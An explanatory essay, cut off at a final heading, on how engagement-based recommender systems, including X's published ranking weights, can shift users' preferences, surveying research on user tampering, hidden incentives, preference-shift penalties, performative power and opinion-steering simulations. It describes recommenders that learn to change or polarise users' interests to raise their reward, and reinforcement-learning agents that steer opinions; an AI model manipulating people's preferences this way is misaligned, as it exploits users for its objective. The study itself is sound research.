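# Influence Operations Through Engagement Signals: How Recommender Feedback and Nudges Could Steer Large Populations

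## How engagement feedback can influence the people who give it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a service sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video in a queue. Most large ones learn from engagement signals, which are recorded actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. The software treats these signals as feedback, so what people do affects what they see later. This may in turn change what they do, and possibly what they want or believe. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them.

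Steering, the broader term, means moving the behaviour or beliefs of many people in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intends it. Concerns about steering cover both deliberate propaganda and software that drifts towards whatever keeps people scrolling. Both depend on how a feed uses people's taps to rank what it shows.

### From taps to a ranking

When someone opens a feed, the service has far more posts available than it could ever show. It starts by collecting candidates, perhaps a few thousand, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular person is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight, which is a number the company picks to say how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

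score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

Engagement ranking puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and needs no predictions.

Suppose, with made-up weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. Post A is a photograph of a harbour. A viewer has a 10% chance of liking it and a 0.2% chance of replying, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.002 × 10 = 0.12. Post B mocks a local politician. The same viewer has a 4% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of replying, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.24. Post B scores twice as high, even though the viewer is two and a half times as likely to like Post A.

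Which post ranks first depends on the weight given to replies. If a reply counted 1, the same as a like, the harbour post would rank first by 0.102 to 0.06. The order flips once a reply is worth a little more than three likes. Whoever sets that weight need not have any opinion about harbours or politicians, and the formula doesn't include anger. Post B could also be a question that people enjoy answering, so it takes measurement to find out whether ranking by replies mostly favours quarrels.

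### What X has published

X, the social network formerly called Twitter and owned by Elon Musk, has released much of its ranking code, so readers can compare this scheme with a working product. The description accompanying the code (X, 2026, version of 15 May) sets out nearly the same steps. One component supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another searches the whole network for posts that match the viewer's past engagement. A neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1 then uses that engagement history to predict fifteen actions for each candidate post, from likes and replies to blocks and reports. The score is the weighted sum described above. X reports having "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which means that the model's estimate of relevance comes almost wholly from what people did before.

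X published the weights later than the rest of this code. It first released the code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The weights seemed to be missing, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted, and without them outsiders could not work out why one post ranked above another. A much larger release followed on 13 August, which Bell (2026) covered that day in *X is testing a tool that will let users see*. That release included the weighting parameters, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

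The August figures below come from a Business Insider analysis that Social Media Today summarised. The later figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread posted around the end of November by Mick, an outsider who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | August 2026 (Social Media Today) | About end of November 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
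| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Reply | 5 | 20 between mutual followers; ordinary replies not listed |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −59 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

In August a reply counted ten times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the made-up example. The ratio was much higher in the formula that Twitter released in 2023. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, that formula counted a like as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes.

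The large negative weights are the biggest departure from the simple scheme. With X's August weights, the harbour post scores 0.06 and the jibe 0.12. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report the jibe, its score drops by 0.234, to about -0.11. Social Media Today calls divisive posting a risky bet, though one that still works, because the penalty applies only for viewers who the model predicts might report the post. The jibe can therefore rank near the top for people who would join the argument and disappear for people who would complain about it.

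*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog walkthrough of the August code, explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post. People often think one report "cancels" 468 likes, but the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large for a small predicted chance of one to matter.

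X's code also adjusts the ranking after it computes the sum. According to the same walk-through, posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third 43.75%, and later ones progressively less, down to a floor of 25%. The code can move one little-seen post by a small account up to about fifteenth place to gather data on it. A further step penalises posts that are too similar to one another, separate rules remove spam and violent material, and the placement of advertisements can reorder what is left. These steps can reverse the order that the sum produced. For example, if we ignore the chance of a report and the harbour post keeps its full 0.06, a jibe from a stranger still ranks above it with 0.09, but a jibe that is its author's third post in the feed drops to 0.0525 and falls below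 it, although the viewer is as likely to reply to the jibe as before.

Passive attention also counts toward a post's score. In the August code, each predicted second spent looking at a post added 0.004. The 2023 formula apparently left such signals out, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed the omission, arguing that people cannot help staring at trashy content they would never choose to share. X now seems to be moving toward these signals. In October 2026, Musk said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), though the effect on feeds was still uncertain.

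All of this describes published code, and outsiders cannot confirm that X's servers run the same code with the same settings. Mick gives the example of labels X has added for posts written to attract replies. By X's own description, a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies. The final switch that would turn this rule on is missing from the public files, but Mick thinks it is probably on. If so, X has begun to correct by hand for a kind of post that its own reply weight encourages.

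### The loop closes

After ranking items, the service records what each person does with the ones it shows them. The model takes this engagement history as input, so recent actions affect its next prediction almost immediately. Engineers also retrain the model on the accumulated logs, which changes its predictions for everyone, but more slowly.

Suppose the viewer who saw the jibe had a 2% chance of replying to posts of that kind in March and has a 4% chance in June. This person may always have enjoyed political arguments, and the system has found that out, or three months of jibes may have given them the habit. The log looks the same in both cases, and the ranking responds by showing more jibes. The difference matters for steering because only in the second case has the feed changed the person's inclinations.

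Ashton and Franklin (2022) focus on this difficulty in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They argue that when a system keeps relearning from its users, it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to act in ways that raise its score. Behaviour and preference also cause each other, so a person who has argued online every evening for a month may come to think of themselves as someone who likes arguing. People can also only choose from what is on offer, so a log of reactions to a ranked feed contains no reactions to the posts the ranking left out.

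A shift in preferences isn't necessarily bad. People take up running or opera because something exposed them to it, and many are glad they did. Ashton and Franklin propose asking people about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. For example, a person may enjoy a kind of film but wish they didn't, and clicks record only the enjoyment. They acknowledge a weakness in the proposal, since a recommender could influence meta-preferences too.

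### Nudges, persuasion and manipulation

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that alters behaviour without forbidding any option or changing prices much. In the standard example, many more people are registered as organ donors when the form registers them unless they opt out, because changing a default takes effort. Putting one post above another is a nudge in this sense, because the reader can still scroll past it.

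Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind that the person can generally see. Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the existing definitions and found that they combine four elements in different ways: an incentive to influence, an intent to do so, covertness, and harm. The definitions share the idea of influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of engaging it. The boundary between manipulation and nudging is blurred. Carroll and colleagues note that one might call the organ-donation default a beneficial manipulation, but might also object that it bypasses deliberation.

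Writers' most consequential disagreement about manipulation is whether it requires intent. Daniel Susser and co-authors, whose definition Carroll and colleagues quote, say that manipulation must be intentional and covert, and must exploit weaknesses in how someone decides. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulators need not be aware that they intend to manipulate, as long as they intend some goal and are reckless about the means. Zachary Kenton and co-authors, writing about language models, leave intent out of their definition. Writers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Ashton and Franklin hold that a person can be manipulated while knowing perfectly well how the manipulation works.

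These differences affect which cases count as manipulation. If a feed has made its users angrier because anger brought replies, but nobody at the company wanted that outcome, it is hard to identify a manipulator under Susser's definition. Under Baron's, the managers who saw the figures and carried on might qualify. Carroll and colleagues suggest that software can be said to have intent, without assuming it has a mind, if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They concede that there is no agreed test for this. The word "steering" avoids the dispute because one can measure whether a population changed before deciding whether anyone is to blame.

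### Who or what does the steering

A platform's owner sets the weights and can change them at will. In July 2026 X began to favour posts from mutual followers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). In the August code, the reply weight for original posts is 20 instead of 5 when the author and the viewer follow each other. According to Mick's figures, the penalty for "not interested" rose in four steps between August and the end of November. Most of this looks like ordinary product tuning, but the same access would let an owner favour a person or a party. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, has said that earlier versions of the code openly favoured Musk's own posts. Governments can also influence recommendations through the law. The August code contains a filter, written to comply with Brazilian electoral law, that keeps certain posts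 out of recommendations during the country's 2026 elections.

Outsiders with no access to the code can still supply its input. False engagement consists of likes, views, comments or follows that bots, paid accounts or coordinated users produce to make content look popular. Much of it is commercial. It becomes part of an influence operation when it serves an organised attempt to shape public opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it or how it works. Investigators have documented many such operations. On X, the formula does not add a fixed number of points to a post's score for each fake like, but false engagement could still have indirect effects. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* says coordinated reports might affect the training of the model or the moderation systems, and by Mick's reading, early likes help decide which new posts from smaller accounts the system tests on strangers. The code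 does not show how much false signals achieve in practice.

A recommender can influence people without anyone choosing the direction. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Their example is a recommender built to maximise engagement, which draws users into a long video series they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours. Ashton and Franklin add that a recommender can predict people better by making them more predictable. Researchers have proved mathematically that such incentives exist in simplified systems. A system with such an incentive may still fail to influence people, because it may have too little data to discover the strategy or too little power over people for the strategy to raise its reward.

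A recommender's influence on its users depends heavily on how far ahead it optimises. No system can get a person addicted with a single post, as Carroll and colleagues observe, but one that optimises over many steps could change somebody gradually. X's published formula scores each post by the reactions it is likely to get now, and has no term for how the viewer will behave next month. That leaves less room for anything like planning, but retraining on people's changed behaviour can still shift a feed a long way without it.

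In practice, the sources of influence mix. An outsider who writes posts to provoke replies relies on the weight the owner gave to replies and on a model that has learned who tends to reply.

### Four questions for the evidence

Research on steering users ranges from mathematical models to leaked company documents, and people often cite one kind of finding as if it were another. Four questions help distinguish them.

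1. **Did exposure change?** A new weight reorders the feed, but people may scroll past the posts it promotes, or meet the same material elsewhere. Ranking code can at best show what a platform would put in front of someone.

2. **Did behaviour or belief change?** The two can come apart. Someone may spend longer on an app, or reply to far more political posts, with no change in how they vote or what they think of the other side. A reply is often a sign of disagreement.

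3. **Did the change last?** A survey taken minutes after someone reads a post measures something different from one taken three months later. Short studies can also miss slow effects that build up through retraining.

4. **Did it go where someone chose?** An influence operation may win millions of views and move nobody towards its sponsor's position. A feed that nobody aimed at anything may still make its users more hostile to their opponents. To show directed steering, a study has to identify the intended direction and then find that people moved that way more than they would have done otherwise.

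## What mathematical models and simulations show

A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period can sometimes get more of it by changing users' preferences than by catering to the ones they already have. Simple arithmetic with two kinds of news shows why.

### Calm news and sensational news

Suppose a user clicks on a calm news item with probability 0.5 and on a sensational one with probability 0.4. Each sensational item the service shows raises the probability of clicking on the next sensational one by 0.05, up to 0.8. Calm items change neither probability. The expected number of clicks from a feed that shows only one kind of item is the sum of the click probabilities for the items shown.

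| Round | Calm: chance of a click | Calm: total so far | Sensational: chance of a click | Sensational: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.65 | 3.15 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.70 | 3.85 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4.60 |
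| 9 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.80 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.80 | 6.20 |

The sensational feed falls behind in the first two rounds, catches up in total clicks after five, and finishes with 6.2 clicks to the calm feed's 5.0. A system that picks whatever is most likely to get the next click shows calm news in round one. Calm news changes nothing, so the system makes the same choice in every later round. A system would start with the sensational items, despite the early loss, only if it counted clicks more than five rounds ahead.

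Engineers can build such systems with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of actions brings the largest total reward. They usually discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step. Over these ten rounds, the sensational feed has the higher discounted total only if a click counts for at least about 70% as much as a click one round earlier. The result also depends on how quickly the user changes. If each sensational item raised the chance of a click by 0.02 instead of 0.05, ten rounds of sensational news would bring 4.9 clicks, fewer than calm news. Over twenty rounds, sensational news would bring more clicks, 11.8 compared with 10.

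By the end, the user's appetite for sensational news has doubled, which is a preference shift in the sense defined earlier. The total doesn't measure whether the user is glad of the change. The result depends entirely on the assumption that seeing sensational news increases the user's appetite for it. If the user tired of it instead, there would be no reason for the same far-sighted system to show it.

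### From hidden incentives to user tampering

Machine learning usually assumes that the data a system meets in use will resemble the data it trained on. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what happens when a system's outputs break that assumption by changing its own inputs, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can score higher by getting better at prediction. It can also score higher if its recommendations change who uses the service, or what users like, in ways that make clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call theLatter a form of cheating in cases like news, but they don't think such shifts are bad in general. A good collision alarm, for example, makes its own forecasts false by helping drivers avoid the crashes it predicts.

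They also define two terms for incentives. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is hidden if the system, because of how it trains, would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited data. In the news example, the incentive to push sensational items is present for both systems but hidden from the one that optimises only for the next click. An engineer may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, then change the training method, which could reveal it.

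In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) examined computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might learn to alter its users' interests. They began by diagramming the causes and effects. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A correct diagram therefore needs a variable for users' interests, which the software never observes.

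Once the diagram includes a person's hidden interests, recommendations can raise engagement in two ways. They can lead directly to clicks, as intended, or they can change the person's interests in a way that leads to later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that user tampering is learnable if a system can raise its expected reward in the second way. They say a trained system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect interests. Applying these definitions doesn't require deciding whether software can have intentions, which was the unresolved question in the dispute about manipulation.

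Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, to see whether a learning algorithm would take the second route. Each user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised a user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule, in simplified form, on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and his co-authors, which looked at people who saw opposing views on social media.

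The trained recommender went through three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out sources, which sorted left-wing users from right-wing ones. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on, having become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whose interests the rule did not affect, got centrist articles. The pattern also appeared with simulated users who were not part of the training.

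A much cruder method, which recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a reason for more concern, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one with similar rewards existed. In this simulation at least, a company would also have lost very little by avoiding the tampering.

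They doubt there is a quick fix. One idea is to model a user's interests at the start and reward the recommender according to that model, so that changing the user's interests doesn't increase its reward. But people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Someone who took up politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

### Comparing a feed with a "natural" change

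To address that difficulty, researchers need some baseline for how people would have changed anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed one and tested it on simulated users.

The model represents a user's preferences and each item of content as lists of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to that user. At each step, the recommender offers a selection, and the user chooses from it at random, with a higher chance of choosing items they value more. The user also forms expectations about what the feed will offer in future. Their preferences then shift towards ones that the expected feed would satisfy, though their current preferences limit the shift. For example, a person who expects to see almost only football starts to care about football.

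Carroll and colleagues' experiment represented preferences as directions on a circle and started all simulated users near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near either of two other points on the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting preferences toward those points.

They defined the "natural" shift as the change that occurs when a recommender picks items at random. They say the ideal standard would be a person who could access and take in all content, but nobody can collect data from such a person. A random feed is a debatable substitute. It removes the recommender's strategy, but seeing a random sample of everything online is itself unnatural and may change people in ways that nobody would choose.

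Two scores measure how far a recommender has moved someone. Each is based on how much the person would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had been different. The first score uses the preferences they started with, and the second uses those they would have developed with the random feed. The penalty adds both scores to ordinary engagement, with equal weight, in the recommender's training. The following averages come from 1,000 simulated runs in which the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

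| Value of the items users chose | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By the preferences they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By their "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender won the most engagement and drove users' preferences towards a single point. Judged by their original preferences, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. With the penalty, the long-horizon system's users chose items that their earlier selves would also have liked. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which put the system below even the ordinary short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company funded by advertising would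 probably disagree.

A real service can't look up its users' preferences as the simulation can, so the team also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 ten-step records of what earlier recommenders had offered and what users had picked. A recommender trained with the penalty against this learned model did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users. The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It gave the unpenalised long-horizon system a combined score of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, which made the system look safer than it was. It still ranked that system below the penalised one.

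### Why short-sighted training does not remove the problem

In the table above, the short-sighted recommender moved its users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far. So even if looking ahead creates the incentive, training recommenders not to look ahead may not stop them from moving users. X's published formula is an example of a recommender that doesn't look ahead.

Most recommenders occasionally show something other than their best guess to gather data. In the news example, if a short-sighted system shows two sensational items this way, the chance of a click on the next one reaches 0.50, the same as for calm news. A third raises it to 0.55. Sensational news is then the best choice for the next click, so the system shows it in every round from then on. The user ends up in the same state as before, even though the software did no planning.

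Facebook researchers Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) modelled this kind of drift in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* The recommender in their model estimates how much each user will like each item and draws items at random, favouring high scores. They assumed that users drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from those that don't. They report that, under this assumption, preferences never settle without outside intervention. Even a slight liking for a category can lead to a feed with more and more of it, an effect they call preference amplification. In simulations, the chance that a user would like an item rose towards 100% if it began above 50% and fell towards zero if it began below. The effect was stronger when the recommender kept closely to its top-scoring items. Users with some initial taste for even rare material received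 it more and more often.

Bhagat and colleagues also ran a live experiment on a large video recommender. They lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for people who consistently saw a lot of them. Exposure fell, and overall engagement rose by 2%. The experiment tested the remedy but does not show that the recommender had changed anyone's tastes, since these users may have liked such videos from the start or clicked on them without liking them. The rise in engagement does suggest that the recommender had been showing them more of these videos than was best for engagement.

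The incentive can also return through the tools that engineers use to tune a system. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. They set the learner to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate, and with a simple training method it almost never did. Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common, especially with large populations and short intervals. Each learner still ignored the future, but those that happened to cooperate were collecting the benefits of their earlier moves by the time they were compared, so the tuning process kept them and discarded the others.

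Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, failed the test even without the tuning. In three runs out of five, a learner set to ignore the future cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its moves, so it was usually cooperating again when the reward for its previous cooperation arrived, and the method credited that reward to the current move instead of the previous one.

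The same team then simulated a news service. Showing a topic at the top always raised a user's interest in it, and users returned more often when the top story interested them more. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users' interests drifted faster and further. The audience also changed faster, typically ending up as a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation, and they conclude that recommenders need a different remedy.

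A company that never uses population-based training may still have a loop of this kind, because it compares versions of its product. If each version of a ranking model is optimised only for the next click, but managers keep the version with the most active users after three months, their choice favours any version whose users have changed in profitable ways. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) make this point in general terms in *Performative Power*, where they count A/B testing, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results, as a way of optimising over how people react. Krueger and colleagues note that the problem could arise wherever training relies on human feedback, which would include chatbots trained on user approval.

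### Measuring the power to move people

How much a company could gain in this way depends on how far its choices can move people at all. Performative power is the measure that Hardt and colleagues propose for this:

P = the maximum, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is some current fact about user u, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new ranking model. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E takes the average over chance. In the news example, suppose the service now shows only calm items and its one alternative is to show ten sensational ones. If z is the user's probability of clicking on sensational news, the switch raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, so P is 0.4. If the switch had no effect on half the users,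 P would be 0.2.

Hardt and colleagues use the measure to separate learning from steering. A firm that learns fits the best model to its data as given, while a firm that steers also takes into account how its model will change the data. They prove that steering can lower the firm's loss by at most 4LP compared with learning alone, where L is the sensitivity of the loss to changes in the data. Steering therefore gains almost nothing when P is near zero.

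In a simplified model of a market where people adapt to a firm's decisions only as far as the benefit justifies the effort, a firm's power P is greatest when it is a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, P falls to zero for both. If competitors collude, their separate powers add up. Competition probably limits power less in social media, because a rival network without a person's friends on it is a poor substitute.

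*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later account of this line of research, notes that the measure can be used both to examine what a platform could plausibly do and to estimate the effect of something it did. But the definition is broad. If z is watch time, P includes people watching whatever they are shown, with no change in what they want or believe. And because P measures how far users move but not in which direction, a platform that scatters its users at random can have as much performative power as one that moves them all the same way.

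### Steering a connected population

The models described so far treat each user separately, but real users also influence one another. Opinion dynamics is the study of how beliefs change in groups through such influence. Its models usually represent an opinion as a yes or no, a point on a scale, or a position between two extremes such as −1 and 1 (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Opinion dynamics*). In the classic model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. Several recent papers add a recommender and treat it like a thermostat, as a device for bringing a system to a chosen setting.

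Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, ask how a recommender could bring everyone to the opinion 1. In their model, a person's next opinion is a mixture of the neighbours' average and a response to the recommendation. If the person's opinion is x and the recommended one is u, the response is

u × exp(−α(u − x)²)

The response equals u when the two opinions are the same and shrinks towards zero as the difference between them grows. A larger α means a person will entertain a narrower range of views.

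The first case is a recommender that sends everyone the same message and never changes it. With α at 4, a mild message of 0.5 eventually brings the whole population to 0.5, wherever it started. For messages above about 0.78, the outcome depends on the starting point. The formula gives two stable outcomes for a message of 0.9. A population that already agrees on a view above roughly 0.55 moves to 0.9, while one that agrees on a view below that ends up at about 0.05, far lower than the 0.5 it would reach with the mild message.

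Part of this backfire comes from how the formula treats rejection. When people reject a message, their response is close to zero, which is also the value for a neutral opinion. Someone at 0.3 who rejects a message of 0.9 therefore moves towards neutral, although one might expect their opinion to stay the same.

Personalised recommendations avoid the trap. Grünter and colleagues prove that the best policy is to show each person, at every step, the opinion that will move them furthest towards the target in that step. With α at 4, a neutral person gets a message of about 0.35, someone at 0.3 gets about 0.53, and only people already beyond 0.875 get the full 1. The policy brings everyone to the target from any starting point. Unlike the sensational feed in the news example, it needs no foresight, because the operator's goal is the opinion itself. Separate actors could also carry it out without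 a central controller, because anyone who knows α and can observe a person's opinion can work out the right message.

The proof assumes that the operator knows each person's opinion exactly and can find content to match any position. It also assumes that everyone has the same α and that nobody clings to an original view or leaves the service out of boredom. An operator who is uncertain about α can assume the narrowest plausible range of tolerance and still succeed, though more slowly, but assuming too wide a range can fail. The numerical illustration simulates 20 people.

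*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models a recommender whose operator wants engagement and has no target opinion. Users hold opinions on several topics, influence their neighbours, and are drawn back towards their inner beliefs. The recommender's objective rewards engagement and penalises extreme opinions, departures from where opinions would have settled without the recommender, and heavy exposure. Engagement is the product of a user's opinion and the recommendation, so it grows as both become more extreme in the same direction. A user at 2 who receives a recommendation of 2 yields four times as much engagement as a user at 1 who receives a 1.

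Mariano and Frasca prove that the system stays stable if

the penalties on extremity and departure, added together > (engagement weight)² ÷ (4 × exposure penalty)

where one takes the smallest penalties and the largest engagement weight across users and topics. If the two penalties on the left add up to 1 and the exposure penalty is also 1, any engagement weight below 2 is safe. Beyond the limit, stability is no longer guaranteed. In two of their three worked examples opinions grow without bound, and in the third no best policy exists. Opinions that go to infinity are a product of the model's linear equations, and the examples involve a single user with two topics, so the failures do not depend on the network. The inequality is more useful as a design rule, because it says how much restraint a given reward for engagement requires. Applying it takes full knowledge of everyone's opinions and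 of a network that never changes, which Mariano and Frasca acknowledge nobody has in practice. A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds that the ideal policy may need the opinions of the entire network to set a single person's recommendation.

*Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) adds outsiders who try to steer a population's opinions. Its recommender chooses which people a user hears from by connecting those with similar opinions. Suppose it connects people whose opinions on a single topic lie within 0.2 of each other. Users at 0.10 and 0.25 will meet and converge at 0.175, while a third at 0.80 hears from neither. Chen and colleagues show how populations split into separate clusters in this way. The outsiders,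 called "propagators", try to bring the group to a predefined opinion at the lowest cost, and the team uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy for them. The team reports that this worked in simulations built on data from the review site Yelp. The propagators resemble an influence operation more closely than anything else in this literature, but the simulated users have no defence against them except holding opinions too far away to be influenced.

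### Simulated users do what their designers assume

Each of these results depends on a rule that researchers chose for how people react, and the rules conflict. When a left-wing user sees a series of right-wing articles, the user becomes more interested in such articles in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, but more interested in left-wing ones in Kasirzadeh and Evans's. Under the formula of Grünter and colleagues, views that distant barely influence the user. A strategy that works on one of these simulated populations could fail on another or push people the opposite way.

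The researchers acknowledge this. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news simulation happens "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be advantageous, and say that not all real settings will be like it. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, studies recommenders deliberately rewarded for changing users' politics. Sparr says the thesis does not try to prove that such manipulation is happening or is possible with current methods.

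One reply is that some of the findings are about algorithms, with the users serving only as a fixed background. Krueger and colleagues kept the simulated users the same and changed only whether population-based training was used. They concluded that a change in training can expose an incentive nobody meant to pursue. That conclusion depends on users being influenceable in some profitable way, but not on the details. Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram also assumes little about users, only that recommendations affect interests and that interests affect clicks. I think this reply succeeds, but it establishes only that the danger is possible, not how large the effect on an actual person would be.

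Carroll and colleagues learn users' behaviour from a platform's records instead of specifying it in advance, though they must still assume how people choose among items they like to different degrees. Their method also needs records from many different recommenders, or it will have little basis for predicting what a new one would do. So far they have tried it only on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up to check the answers, which isn't possible with real people.

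Performative power can be estimated by experiment without a theory of why users react, because its definition only compares what people do under one action with what they would do under another. Hardt and colleagues show how swapping the first and second items on a page could give a lower bound. If the swap changes how many people choose the item that was on top, the platform's power is at least as large as that effect, because it could make the swap for everyone. This assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another does, which is doubtful in a social network.

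P is a maximum over everything a platform could do, so a single experiment that switches the platform's algorithm on or off can only give a lower bound on P. A large effect proves that the power exists, but a small effect shows only that this change moved people little during the period studied, and another change might move them more.

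## Experiments with real and falsified popularity

The designers of a simulation decide how much its users copy one another. To measure how much real people do, researchers have given some participants true or false information about what others chose, then compared their choices with those of participants who weren't given any.

False engagement could change people's choices through copying or promotion. In copying, someone sees that a post has 10,000 likes, takes this as a sign that it is good, and likes it too. This can happen without a recommender, as long as the count is visible. In promotion, the ranking software treats the fake likes as feedback and moves the post up, so more people come across it even if the count is hidden.

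On a real platform, people usually copy the likes they see while the ranking also promotes whatever has the most likes, but these two effects call for different remedies. Hiding like counts prevents copying, but the service may still promote whatever has the most fake likes. If the ranking ignores suspicious likes but the displayed total still includes them, people can still copy.

### Eight versions of the same chart

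Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Their downloads measured each song's quality, meaning only its popularity when nobody knows what others chose. The site randomly assigned each of the other visitors to one of eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started at zero.

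In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among people choosing independently. Particular songs also did better in some worlds than in others. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

The team ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in a fresh random order, so a song's download count did not affect its position. This tested copying alone. The second version added promotion by listing the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Success became more unequal and less predictable. Promotion probably explains much of the increase, but the layout also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of promotion.

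### Turning the chart upside down

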